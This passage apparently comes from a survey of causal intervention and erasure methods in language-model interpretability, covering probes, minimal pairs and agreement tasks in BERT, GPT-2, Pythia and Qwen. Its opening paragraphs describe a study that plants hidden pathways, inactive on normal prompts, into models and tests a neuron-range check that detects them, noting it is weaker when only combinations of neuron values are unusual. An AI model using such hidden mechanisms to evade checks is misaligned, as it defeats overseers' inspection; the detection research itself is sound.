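Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how to detect such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, so the models behaved as before. One task was choosing the right verb form after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet". Liu and Chen then ran interventions meant to make the model choose the other form. Switching off the hidden pathways showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

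Measuring how far the edited vector is from natural ones worked poorly as a check. For two common distance measures, the area under the ROC curve was never above 0.62 on any task, where 0.5 is guessing. Liu and Chen's check instead keeps each neuron in later layers within its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but was much less reliable in the larger models when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

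In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions showed signs of depending on neurons operating outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for agreement, but only when the search couldn't use the directions that normally carry the answer. So the problem may be rare in ordinary experiments, although the check can't detect every form of it.

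Liu and Chen studied interventions that were predicted to produce a specific answer, but in an erasure experiment the prediction is often only that the model will do worse, which is much more likely to come true by accident. Clamping later neurons to their normal ranges after an erasure would test whether the new errors depend on abnormal activity. If most of the errors disappeared, those errors would be poor evidence about how the model normally works.

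### What the readout is for

Researchers also disagree about which measure to use, largely because they want to answer different questions. Elazar and colleagues ask whether a property matters for a chosen task, in their case word prediction. Masked-word accuracy is the right measure of whether part of speech helps BERT predict words. A minimal-pair test would address a narrower question. Elazar and colleagues don't rank properties by importance, because the erasures removed different amounts from the vectors.

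Lasri and colleagues take BERT's success at agreement as proof that it uses grammatical number, and search for the encoding it uses. The same null result can therefore lead them and Elazar and colleagues to different conclusions. Suppose that an edit hides number from linear probes but changes neither perplexity nor agreement accuracy. By Elazar and colleagues' reasoning, the unchanged perplexity is some evidence that number contributes little to ordinary word prediction. By Lasri and colleagues' reasoning, the edit missed the encoding that BERT uses, which also weakens the conclusion about word prediction.

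Agarwal and colleagues call targeted evaluations "the gold standard" for measuring a model's syntactic knowledge, because probe scores did not predict minimal-pair accuracy. Elazar and colleagues had similarly found that a probe's accuracy on a property in BERT was almost unrelated to the harm done by erasing that property, although they compared only six properties.

Agarwal and colleagues compared different models, some of which might have had better vectors in general. To control for this, they trained a probe on similarities in word meaning, which should benefit from better vectors but not from syntax. An erasure study avoids this problem because it compares a model with an edited version of itself. Without an intervention, a minimal-pair score shows what a model can do but not how it does it.

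| Question | Suitable readout | Meaning of no change after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the property help to predict ordinary words? | Perplexity or masked-word accuracy | It contributes little, or the edit missed it |
| Which encoding of the property does the model use? | A task that needs the property and that the model does well | The model uses another encoding or another copy |
| Which grammatical distinctions can the model make? | Minimal pairs, with no edit needed | The edited model can still make them |
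| Does the model use nested structure? | Pairs that defeat rules based on word order, compared with simple pairs | It doesn't need the erased property to apply structure, or the edit missed it |

Lasri and colleagues' requirement is harder to meet for structure than for number. Every agreement sentence requires number, but the first-noun and nearest-noun rules both give the wrong verb form in only some, such as "The bankers knew the officer near the parents smiles".
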